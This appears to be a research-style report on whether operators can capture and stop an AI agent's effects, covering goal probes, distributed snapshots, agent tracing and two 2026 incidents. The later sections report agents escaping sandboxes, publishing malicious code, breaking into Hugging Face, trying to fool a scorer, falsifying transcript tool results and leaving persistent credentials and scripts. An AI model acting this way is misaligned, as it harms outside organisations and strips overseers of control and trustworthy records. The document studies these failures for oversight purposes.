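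An operator who has a copy of the agent and only wants to know its next move would learn more by running the copy for one more step, with its tools disconnected, than by using the probe. Even after the model had finished reasoning, the probe was wrong about a third of the time, while forced choices at the end of the trace in Okcu and colleagues' maze always matched the move.

### Goals as dispositions

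People cite a goal to explain many actions at once. On one view, a goal is a disposition, a tendency to act in certain ways across many situations. Arghal and colleagues trace this view partly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's work with a formal measure of how well an assumed goal predicts an agent's behaviour.

Suppose the invoice agent's goal is to shut the suppliers' accounts. On this view, having this goal means the agent would delete the records if it could, look for another way if the deletion failed, and perhaps ask for wider permissions if it lacked them. A snapshot records the agent in only one of these situations. Similarly, a photograph of a glass on a shelf doesn't show that the glass would break if dropped.

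A good reply to this argument is that a model's dispositions must depend on its weights and the text it has read, and a complete record contains both. Similarly, a glass is fragile because of its structure, which an expert could examine without dropping it. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can recognise a goal in the record without running the model in other situations.

In one of Arghal and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b was placed in mazes where a locked door blocked the way, and it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. An agent that only wanted to reach the goal would do this, but so would one that was also attracted to keys, so other situations are needed to tell them apart.

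The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key, though many wrong moves would do so by chance. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody could have seen this in the agent's behaviour while the key was needed.

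### Evidence that a goal can show in the activations

Arghal and colleagues also found information about the goal inside the model. When they used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, the goal's estimated position was on average less than two squares from the true one, even in the largest mazes.

On average across maze sizes, about 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate idea of the maze. Someone who looked only at its behaviour might have concluded that it was not pursuing the goal at all.

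However, representing the goal's position is different from aiming to reach it. The prompt included that position, so the probe may only have recovered information from the input.

Arghal and colleagues also edited the activations to change the represented position of the agent or the goal. The edits changed the model's choices only when they covered every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the move. Editing every layer at the maze tokens is close to showing the model a different maze, so it does little to distinguish a goal from a description of the surroundings.

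Models whose training gave them an unusual tendency provide better evidence. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden motive even when the prompt was to multiply two numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that language well before the model began writing in it. The researchers later found training examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in its original language.

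These tendencies were readable before the model acted on them. But the researchers chose the five conversations because the model had switched languages, so the cases don't show how often it represented a foreign language but then answered in English. That figure matters to an operator who has to decide, before the agent acts, what a worrying description means.

If a goal is only a disposition, two agents with different goals may have very similar activations whenever both goals call for the same action. A reading taken in one situation would be a poor guide to behaviour in others. If a model instead stores its goal in a stable form, the same pattern of activations should appear in many situations, including those where the goal is irrelevant. Changing that pattern should change the agent's behaviour in all of them.

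The multiplication example fits the prediction that a goal can show up where it is irrelevant. None of these experiments edited a goal in one situation and followed the agent through others, which would test the last prediction. Both views could be partly right, since a model might store some goals in a stable form while others exist only as many separate habits.

The maze results may also not carry over to an agent that does office work. The mazes have four possible moves and a goal clearly stated in the prompt, and all the measurements come from one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in larger models and in those with additional training to follow instructions. A leading model might settle on an action earlier than gpt-oss-20b does, or plan further ahead, so an operator can't assume that it commits halfway through its trace.

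The invoice agent may not have settled on a goal. Paying the five invoices is a sensible step under either meaning of "close the accounts", so the agent could have made the first three payments without choosing between them. It might choose only when it has to decide what to do with the records. If the operator stopped it before then, a tool that reported either meaning as the agent's goal would be wrong, even if most replays ended with the records deleted.

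## Whether actions outside the model can be captured together

Even a perfect reading of the model would leave out much of what the invoice agent has begun. To include the bank, the mail server and the second agent, an operator has to combine records that several machines made at slightly different times, and the result can be wrong even if every record is accurate.

### How accurate records can contradict each other

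Suppose the firm gives the agent a budget of £1,000. The harness tracks how much is left, and the bank keeps a total of the payment orders it has received. After payment 1, for £200, the harness shows £800 and the bank shows £200. Payment 2 is for £300.

The operator copies the harness's balance just before the agent sends payment 2, and the bank's total two seconds later, just after the order arrives. The copies show £800 and £500, which makes £1,300. The £300 payment is counted twice, because the bank's copy includes it as received while the harness's copy was made before it was sent. If the operator restored the agent from the harness's copy, it would send payment 2 again.

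With the opposite timing, the copies show £500 at the harness and £200 at the bank, so £300 seems to have vanished. This state did exist while the order was travelling between the two, so the snapshot only needs to record the order in transit as well.

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, give the usual definition. A snapshot of several machines is consistent if, whenever one machine's record shows that it received a message, the sender's record shows that it sent it. Suppose the harness had sent $n$ messages to the bank when the operator copied its state, and the bank had received $m$ when the operator copied the bank's. Consistency requires

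$$n \geq m,$$

and messages $m+1$ to $n$ were then in transit. In the bad case above, $n$ is 1 and $m$ is 2.

Copying both machines at the same instant would avoid the problem, but each has its own clock, and the two clocks usually differ slightly.

### The Chandy-Lamport algorithm

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives the standard solution, an algorithm that lets machines record their own states while they keep working. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too big for one photograph, the photographers can't all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving.

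It treats the system as a set of processes joined by one-way channels. The state of a channel is whatever one process has sent along it and the other hasn't yet received. A special message, the marker, separates the messages a process sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards. The steps are:

1. One process starts by recording its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels.
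2. When a process that hasn't recorded its state receives a marker, it does so at once. It records the channel that brought the marker as empty, then sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. When a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records that channel's contents. These are the messages that arrived along it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.
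4. Once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, someone collects the records.

In the invoice example, suppose the harness starts the snapshot and then sends payment 2. Soon after, the bank forwards a £50 refund from the first supplier, which reduces the bank's total and will increase the harness's balance.

| Event | Harness | Bank | In transit afterwards | Added to the snapshot |
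|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness records its state and sends a marker | £800 | £200 | To bank: marker | Harness: £800 |
| Harness sends payment 2 | £500 | £200 | To bank: marker, then £300 | |
| Bank sends the refund | £500 | £150 | To bank: marker, then £300. To harness: £50 | |
| Marker reaches the bank, which records its state and sends a marker back | £500 | £150 | To bank: £300. To harness: £50, then marker | Bank: £150. Channel to bank: empty |
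| Payment 2 reaches the bank | £500 | £450 | To harness: £50, then marker | |
| Refund reaches the harness | £550 | £450 | To harness: marker | Channel to harness: £50 |
| Marker reaches the harness | £550 | £450 | Nothing | Recording ends |

The snapshot contains £800, £150 and a refund of £50 in transit, which add up to £1,000. Payment 2 is missing from both sides' records, so they agree.

The system was never in the recorded state. By the time the bank sent the refund, the harness had already sent payment 2 and had £500 left. But neither event depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order with the same final result. If the bank had sent the refund first, the harness would have had £800 while the refund was on its way. Chandy and Lamport prove that such a reordering always exists, so the system could have gone from its state when recording began to the recorded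 state, and from there to its state when recording ended.

That limits what an operator can conclude. Chandy and Lamport designed the algorithm to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as "Harlow Print has received a letter". If the snapshot shows a letter as received, it had arrived by the time recording ended. If the snapshot shows none, no letter had arrived when recording began, but one may have arrived since.

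The proof also assumes that channels deliver every message intact, in the order sent and within a finite time. It assumes that every process follows the rules and that markers can reach every process from wherever the recording starts. The order matters because if payment 2 overtook the marker, the bank would record £450 instead of £150, and the snapshot would again total £1,300.

### Why a bank can't be part of the snapshot

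A firm could make its own machines follow these rules, with the two agents' harnesses and the supplier database passing markers to one another. But the bank, the mail server and suppliers' websites wouldn't recognise a marker, and a bank has little reason to record its internal state whenever a customer's agent asks. Requests to these services may also travel over separate connections and arrive out of order. People can also carry information through channels that no machine records, as when a supplier reads a letter and then phones the bank.

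*Safe to Resume?* (2026) adapts Chandy and Lamport's model to AI agents and puts payment systems, mailboxes and other remote services in an "outside world" that doesn't return to its earlier state when someone restores the agent. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same difficulty for ordinary computer systems, where a cash machine can't take back the money it has dispensed. Their remedy is to make sure the system can recover its current state before it sends anything outside. A harness that followed this rule would save the agent's state along with each payment order before sending it, so that restoring the agent couldn't return it to a point before an order the bank already has.

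*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that comes closer to a combined snapshot. It saves the agent's files and running programs, but it can't copy an outside service, because the provider owns the service's state. Instead, it routes the agent's requests through a go-between that records how to reverse each change, for example by keeping the old values of database rows. This added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks. Of the nine earlier tools that Guo and colleagues compared, six didn't cover outside services, and none fully coordinated the agent's local state with the state of those services.

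Planarian can help an operator restore a database, but it can't show what the bank did with payment 2. It also takes its snapshots between tool calls, but the invoice agent's harness sends payments in the background, so a call may always be outstanding.

An operator who is willing to stop the agents can get much of what the algorithm provides with a simpler procedure. The operator freezes both agents and only then asks the bank and the mail server for their records. A frozen agent sends nothing, so any order from it in the bank's records must have left before the freeze, and the £1,300 picture can't arise. Stopping first therefore helps even someone who mainly wants an accurate snapshot.

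But the outside records will date from after the stop, and they can still contradict each other. If the operator checks the bank at 23:50 and the mailbox at 00:10, the bank's record may show payment 3 as waiting while the mailbox contains a confirmation that it went through. A person can easily work out what happened here, but it would take much longer with hundreds of services.

### What an unanswered request tells the sender

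The agent still has no reply about payment 2, and it cannot tell whether the order was lost, the reply was lost or the bank is slow. Elnozahy and colleagues note that on an unreliable network, a message lost because the receiver crashed also looks the same as one the network dropped.

Waiting longer makes it less likely that the bank is still processing the order, but doesn't help the agent tell a lost order from a lost reply. Adding more acknowledgements doesn't solve the problem either, since the network can lose the last one.

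Lecture notes from MPI-SWS, a research institute for software systems, show how far good design can reduce the uncertainty. They describe a server that keeps a table of its replies to recognise repeated requests. The server can no longer rely on that table after a restart, so it numbers each period between restarts, and the sender includes in each request the number it received when it first connected. If the number is out of date, the server returns an error instead of carrying out the request. The error means that the money didn't move twice, but the sender still has to find out whether it moved at all.

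The operator can ask the bank whether it made a payment, and a record of the payment settles the question. If the bank has no record, the operator can conclude that it hasn't paid only if the bank records every order before acting on it and hasn't deleted the record. Even then, the order could still be on its way. If the operator asks at 14:05 and a delayed order arrives at 14:06, the bank may pay it after saying it had no record of it. It is safer to ask the bank to refuse the order if it arrives. If a website keeps no history of submitted forms, the operator can't find out from it whether the agent submitted one.

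The harness can at least show which actions need checking. Junjo's *AgentStateSnapshot*, a reference page for an agent-building toolkit, describes a snapshot that counts the tool calls the model has requested and those the harness has accepted, started and completed. It also lists the identifiers of calls still pending. Suppose the invoice agent has made one call for each of payments 1 to 3 and another to start the second agent. The snapshot would probably show four calls started, three completed and payment 2 still pending, so the operator would know to check that payment.

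But two of the three completed calls, the one for payment 3 and the one that started the second agent, are still having effects. An operator who investigated only pending calls would miss both.

### Scheduled jobs, other agents and letters

Payment 3 is fairly easy to find because the bank can list its scheduled orders. Other scheduled jobs may be harder to find. An agent can set a job to run on its own machine, in a cloud account or through someone's calendar, and a copy of the sandbox contains only the jobs scheduled in the sandbox. The operator has to search the log for every call that scheduled a job, then check each place where one was set up. The operator also has to cancel any recurring job, or it will run again after its first effects have been dealt with.

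The second agent is hard to capture because it changes its own state, sends letters and may start further agents. Restoring the first agent can also make their records inconsistent. Suppose the operator takes the first agent back to a point before it asked for the letters. The second agent then has instructions that don't appear in the first agent's restored record. The operator would have to roll back the second agent too, along with anything that had received messages from it. Elnozahy and colleagues call this rollback propagation. If each process saves its checkpoints independently, one rollback can force another until every process is back at the beginning, which is known as the domino effect. The two agents can avoid this by coordinating their snapshots, but restoring those snapshots won't recall letters that have already been sent.

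Once a supplier reads a letter, its remaining effects depend on what the supplier does. The mail server's log records when the letter was delivered and perhaps whether someone opened it, but not whether the supplier has changed its bank details, called a lawyer or told other customers that the firm is closing accounts. The operator can find that out only by asking, and the supplier may not have decided what to do yet.

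### A package that ran on 15 systems

Published software can spread further than a letter because it runs on machines the publisher doesn't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models were supposed to have no internet access, but had it because of a misconfiguration. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

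If the 15 installations were evenly spread, one happened every four minutes. Even a complete snapshot taken 20 minutes after publication would have missed about ten of them, and one taken at the moment of publication would have missed all 15.

The people affected didn't necessarily know either. In the three incidents in the post, models gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published the post, and neither had noticed the access.

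The model's reasoning trace was a poor guide to what was happening outside the model. When other companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners to be scripted parts of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic found only three places in the trace, about 1% of the model's actions, where the model clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet. When Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged that 79% of the results were probably from real systems. Someone who had stopped the agent would therefore have learned more about its effects from the tool results in the log than from the model's comments on them.

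The September assessment also changed the account of who had run the package. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in closed-off environments to check for threats. That makes the effects less serious than if 15 ordinary businesses had run malicious code, although the model later entered one company's live database. Although Anthropic was in effect the package's publisher and had the transcript, it needed weeks to settle on this description.

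Finding the incidents also took a lot of searching. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and missed a fourth incident, from January. A later search scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The Mythos 5 run ended when its session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package. An operator who stopped it then could have read about the planned package in the transcript and prevented its publication. But the earlier package had already run on other people's machines, and stopping the agent could not undo that.

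### Agent identifiers, activity logs and tracing

Much current work on this problem is meant to make an agent's effects easier to find afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, partly as ways to track effects that are delayed or spread across many parties.

An agent identifier is a label that accompanies an agent's actions. If the mail server and the bank both store it, the firm can ask each for everything that came from the invoice agent. An identifier could link the agent's activity at the bank with its activity elsewhere, and link a subagent to the agent that created it. Existing login systems don't do this well. For example, OAuth tokens, the temporary passes that let a program use someone's account, can't make either link, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

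*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that identifiers distinguish individual running agents as well as types of agent or model. If the firm's two agents run on the same model, a label that names only the model wouldn't show which one sent a letter. The paper also recommends logging the whole chain of execution, including each agent's actions, intermediate results and messages to other agents.

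Tracing connects such logs across services. In ordinary web systems, a request receives an identifier when it arrives, and each service that handles it logs the identifier and passes it on, so an engineer can later reconstruct the request's path. *ExecWeave* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents across several layers of software, cites two systems that work this way, Google's Dapper and the academic system X-Trace. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that an agent's trace should also reconstruct the path of a decision, by connecting an action to the prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and handovers that led to it.

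Suppose the invoice agent's run is numbered 70 and the second agent's run is numbered 71, with a note that run 70 started it. Each letter carries the number 71. If a supplier complains, the operator can trace the letter to the second agent, then to the invoice agent's request, then to the phrase "close the accounts". *Always-On Agents* recommends such links for every outside effect, so that someone who finds a bad record can list the effects that came from it.

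This requires much less of the bank than the Chandy-Lamport algorithm does, since the bank only has to store a number with each payment and let the firm search for it. But the firm still can't trace an action past the first party that drops the number, and strangers who install a published package have no reason to report back.

| | Completed | In flight | Delegated | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
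| Harness's activity log | Yes, if the replies are accurate | Shows that payment 2 has no answer | Shows the handover but not what followed | Only calls awaiting approval and any written plan or reasoning it stores |
| Agent identifier | Yes, at services that store it | Lets the bank find payment 2 if the order arrived | Yes, if letters and scheduled jobs carry it | No |
| Tracing across services | Yes, with the steps that led to each action | Shows the last participating service that the order reached | Yes, until someone drops the number | No, except through reasoning stored in the trace |

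Real-time monitoring can shorten the time between an action and its discovery, but it sees only the systems it covers.

The tools are still at an early stage. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds no common format for agents' traces, and few formats that cover reasoning, tool calls, messages between agents and changes in outside systems together. A harness and a bank could each keep good logs that are hard to combine. *AgentTrails* (2026) tries to infer from an ordinary log which tool calls depended on which. If the agent misread an invoice, such a tool might identify the letters that repeated the wrong amount. But there is no benchmark with known correct answers for testing these reconstructions, so an operator can't tell how many dependencies they miss.

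Identifiers also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that someone could steal one, and that leaked activity records could help attackers choose targets. If another program used the invoice agent's identifier, the bank would list payments that the agent never made, and the operator would again find payments in one record that are missing from the other.

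## What investigators could reconstruct from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the models on its own servers and kept transcripts with the full reasoning, so it had far more evidence than a customer would have. OpenAI still took a week after the attack ended to find out that its own agents were responsible.

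OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what an outside team found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The attack in outline

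The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

About 1,200 of the agents found one another through a server that supplied software packages, which they used as a message board. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they started looking for ways to fool it. Many hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack on the company. Agents ran commands on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

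The agents feared that a scorer would check their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test never did this, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags. A perfect reading of the agents' beliefs would have shown an operator why they were attacking Hugging Face, but it would also have given a false picture of how the test was scored.

### What a stop would have shown at each point

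The table gives five moments at which OpenAI could have stopped the runs. Times are in UTC.

| Moment of the stop | What OpenAI knew | What a snapshot could have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, after a security alert | Agents in a test were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | Two administrator accounts and a plug-in that agents had added to the server the day before | The attack on Hugging Face, by agents that had not yet started |
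| 5 July, after the server failed | An intruder had gained administrator control of the server | The accounts, plug-ins and stored files | The model's tendency to build another board |
| 11 July, 04:00 | Nothing about the new board | Hugging Face credentials that an agent had posted there | That most agents would join the attack within hours |
| 12 July, 02:00 | Still nothing | An attack in progress | What the main coordinators would have done next, because their runs had just ended |
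| 19 July, after another security alert | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Agents inside OpenAI's own systems, using keys left over from 13 July | The link to Hugging Face, until the two companies compared records |

On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A more complete snapshot would probably not have changed much, because the responders already had the important facts two weeks before the attack and needed a better rule for when to stop a run.

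Stopping the agents would not have been enough on its own either. On 5 July, OpenAI took the damaged server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It fixed the vulnerability they had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July with a new server. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages through the new server.

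OpenAI had trained the main model while agents had a message board and internet access. Clearing the server removed the old messages but did not change the model. Stopping the agents first gives an operator time to find the cause, but only if they stay stopped until the operator finds it.

At 04:00 on 11 July, only about 20% of the agents on the board had taken any part in the effort against Hugging Face. At about 04:40, one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share of agents that had taken part then rose above 90%. An operator with a snapshot from 04:00 that accurately showed every agent's intentions would have found most of them busy with something else.

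At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed the runs. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. The remaining agents still had the board and the stolen credentials, and about 23 hours later, agents were downloading Hugging Face's private source code. They lost access only when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

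The alert of 19 July is the best evidence for stopping runs early. It came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took full control of a machine. However, the responders didn't know at first which of their many workloads had caused the alert, and an operator can stop runs before investigating only if they can tell which ones to stop. OpenAI is now building tools to halt every run of a given type at once.

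### Rebuilding one week of activity

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team had about 80 at first and about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI later found that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, it searched for every ExploitGym run that had touched the main message board. The team then had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning in total, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

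To find out how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the action that had written each one. The search succeeded for 93. The researchers estimate that they have transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these record only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many have gaps or end early.

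Some gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's computer and memory to an earlier state but left the board as it was. One agent found messages there that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Restoring only part of a system from an old snapshot causes this kind of mismatch.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so nobody could tell which of two agents had acted first. The team found moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the method is least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript.

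Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours to read one transcript and 325,000 hours to read them all. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, for about one week of activity. OpenAI provided the credits free.

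The AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst writing it up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

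Most of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The team could misread the text even when they had the right text. The main coordinating agent used a name beginning with "PHASEONE", which was in the record from the beginning, but for their first two visits the team thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They realised that it was an agent once they had enough transcripts to trace messages to their writers.

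### Why nobody could replay the agents

Replays are the obvious way to find out what the agents that stopped on 12 July would have done next. The outside team couldn't run any with the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and told the team that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating and encrypting a dangerous model was a sensible way to contain it, but it also prevented anyone from taking new readings of its activations.

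A faithful replay would have been difficult anyway, because it would have needed substitutes for Hugging Face, several other outside services and hundreds of agents that were reacting to one another. Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents would eventually have fooled the scorer they imagined, or how they planned to finish their tasks.

OpenAI did run a simpler experiment. It built a test that measures how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym, then changed the model's set-up. In preliminary results, using the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Like editing the instruction in the invoice example, this can show that the set-up matters without anyone reading the model's internals, but it can't show what a particular agent intended on 12 July.

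### A plan spread over hundreds of agents

Several agents each contributed a step to the attack. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day, a second agent found some on the internet and posted them. On 11 July, that second agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, others copied its method, and in the afternoon another agent managed to run commands there. An operator who froze the first agent on 9 July and understood it completely would have found a request for credentials but none of the later steps, which other agents had yet to work out.

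The agents also assigned one another work. The main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the team picked at random had received work that traced back to it, sometimes through other agents. The coordinator sent some assignments for the Hugging Face attack but was not a leader of it, and seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when the results didn't help with its own plan.

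Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the team didn't check the labels in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. If an operator had used a tool to identify one agent's goal, "find out how the scorer works" would have been a correct answer, but it would have sounded much less alarming than the attack it was part of.

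Sometimes even a single action depended on more than one agent. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might count as manipulating a real person, so it asked the board to consent or object. Another agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. If an operator had stopped the first agent while it was waiting, its activations would have contained no decision, because it had left the choice to others.

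The cause of the trouble was also easier to see across many runs than in one. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. A single transcript could show an agent struggling with its task, but not that agents with unsolved tasks were the ones gathering on the board.

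An operator would therefore have needed snapshots of all the agents and the board that were consistent with one another. OpenAI had most of this data on its own servers, but a small part of the communication took place elsewhere, including on an outside file service and in Hugging Face datasets.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that agents had falsified. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed one word appears with a different word as its result. They looked for larger deceptions and found none, but more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. Their AI classifier missed several known cases, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

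At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The reasoning the team saw was always about getting past the automated scorer, not about deceiving people. Some agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

An investigator would normally trust a tool result more than a model's account of its own motives. In this case, the agents falsified some of the tool results, but the team searched for attempts to manipulate the reasoning and found none, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. The agents often wrote openly that they were breaking the rules. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

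The two reports appear to conflict on how far the tampering reached. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside team found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts.

An operator can protect against this by comparing the log with records that the agent can't change. If the invoice agent's transcript contained a confirmation of payment 2, the bank's records would show whether it was genuine. The same precaution applies to the copy of the message board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did so, but can't rule it out.

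### Accounts, keys and scripts that outlasted their runs

The agents left behind many things that continued to work without them. In June, they created administrator accounts on the package server and installed plug-ins that could run commands there. In July, they obtained access passes valid for a year. The accounts, plug-ins and passes would all have remained even if OpenAI had ended the runs that made them.

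Later agents could use what earlier ones had left on the server. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator passes for the server. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found the stolen key in the server's storage and used it to regain control. They did not need to communicate with the agents that had stolen it. Even a perfect snapshot of these later agents when they started would not have contained the key, because the key was on the server.

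Some agents also left scripts that were supposed to wait until the agents had submitted their answers and could no longer act, then report to the board on how the scorer worked. At least one script sent back part of the command that started the scorer. In another case, a background program posted a message about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ends. That transcript may be incomplete, but the end of a transcript is still a poor guide to when an agent's effects stop.

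Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages. They also shut down six sets of programs that models had started. An operator who wanted a complete account of the effects would have had to search the servers for all of these, whatever the agents' transcripts contained.

### How two companies matched their records

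Hugging Face, whose systems were attacked, investigated the intrusion without transcripts from the agents. It noticed the attack, cut off access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have known then that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

Investigators connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face by matching the two companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

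Hugging Face had recorded many of the attack's effects but not the reasoning behind them. That reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts, which OpenAI didn't yet know were relevant. The outside team later relied on both companies' timelines for technical details of the attack. The victim of an attack may hold much of the information about its effects that the agents' operator needs, and may be the first to notice anything.

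### OpenAI's claim about reasoning monitors

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is quite plausible. Agents first made a Hugging Face system disclose private data at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have had to come by early 10 July. By then, agents had reached the internet, set up the board and taken over a sandbox belonging to another company's customer, and had discussed much of this openly in their reasoning.

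But the technical report makes this claim in a single sentence and gives no test results to support it. It doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the alert or how many false alarms the monitors would have raised across tens of thousands of runs. The report describes a preliminary test of a different safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. This model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on. However, those runs came from the attack, so the test doesn't show how often the safeguard would interrupt harmless work.

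An alert also has to lead to a stop. People had already seen a warning on 27 June and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. They don't have to understand what the agents are planning. This combines two of the four views, because the alert comes from the written reasoning and staff stop the activity before anyone has explained it.

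This case makes reasoning monitors look effective partly because these agents revealed so much in their reasoning. A model that left less evidence in its reasoning trace, as GPT-6 Astra does in OpenAI's tests, might have given much less warning.

### Criticism of the investigation's scope

Critics think the outside investigation was too small and too narrow. It dealt almost entirely with 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised boards since May and broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The agreement limited the team to seven questions and excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

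Some critics also reject the word "independent". OpenAI controlled access to the data, provided the credits and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the team to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues reply to part of this in the report. They took no payment, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data each time, which changed the findings substantially. They discovered the falsified tool results only on the third visit.

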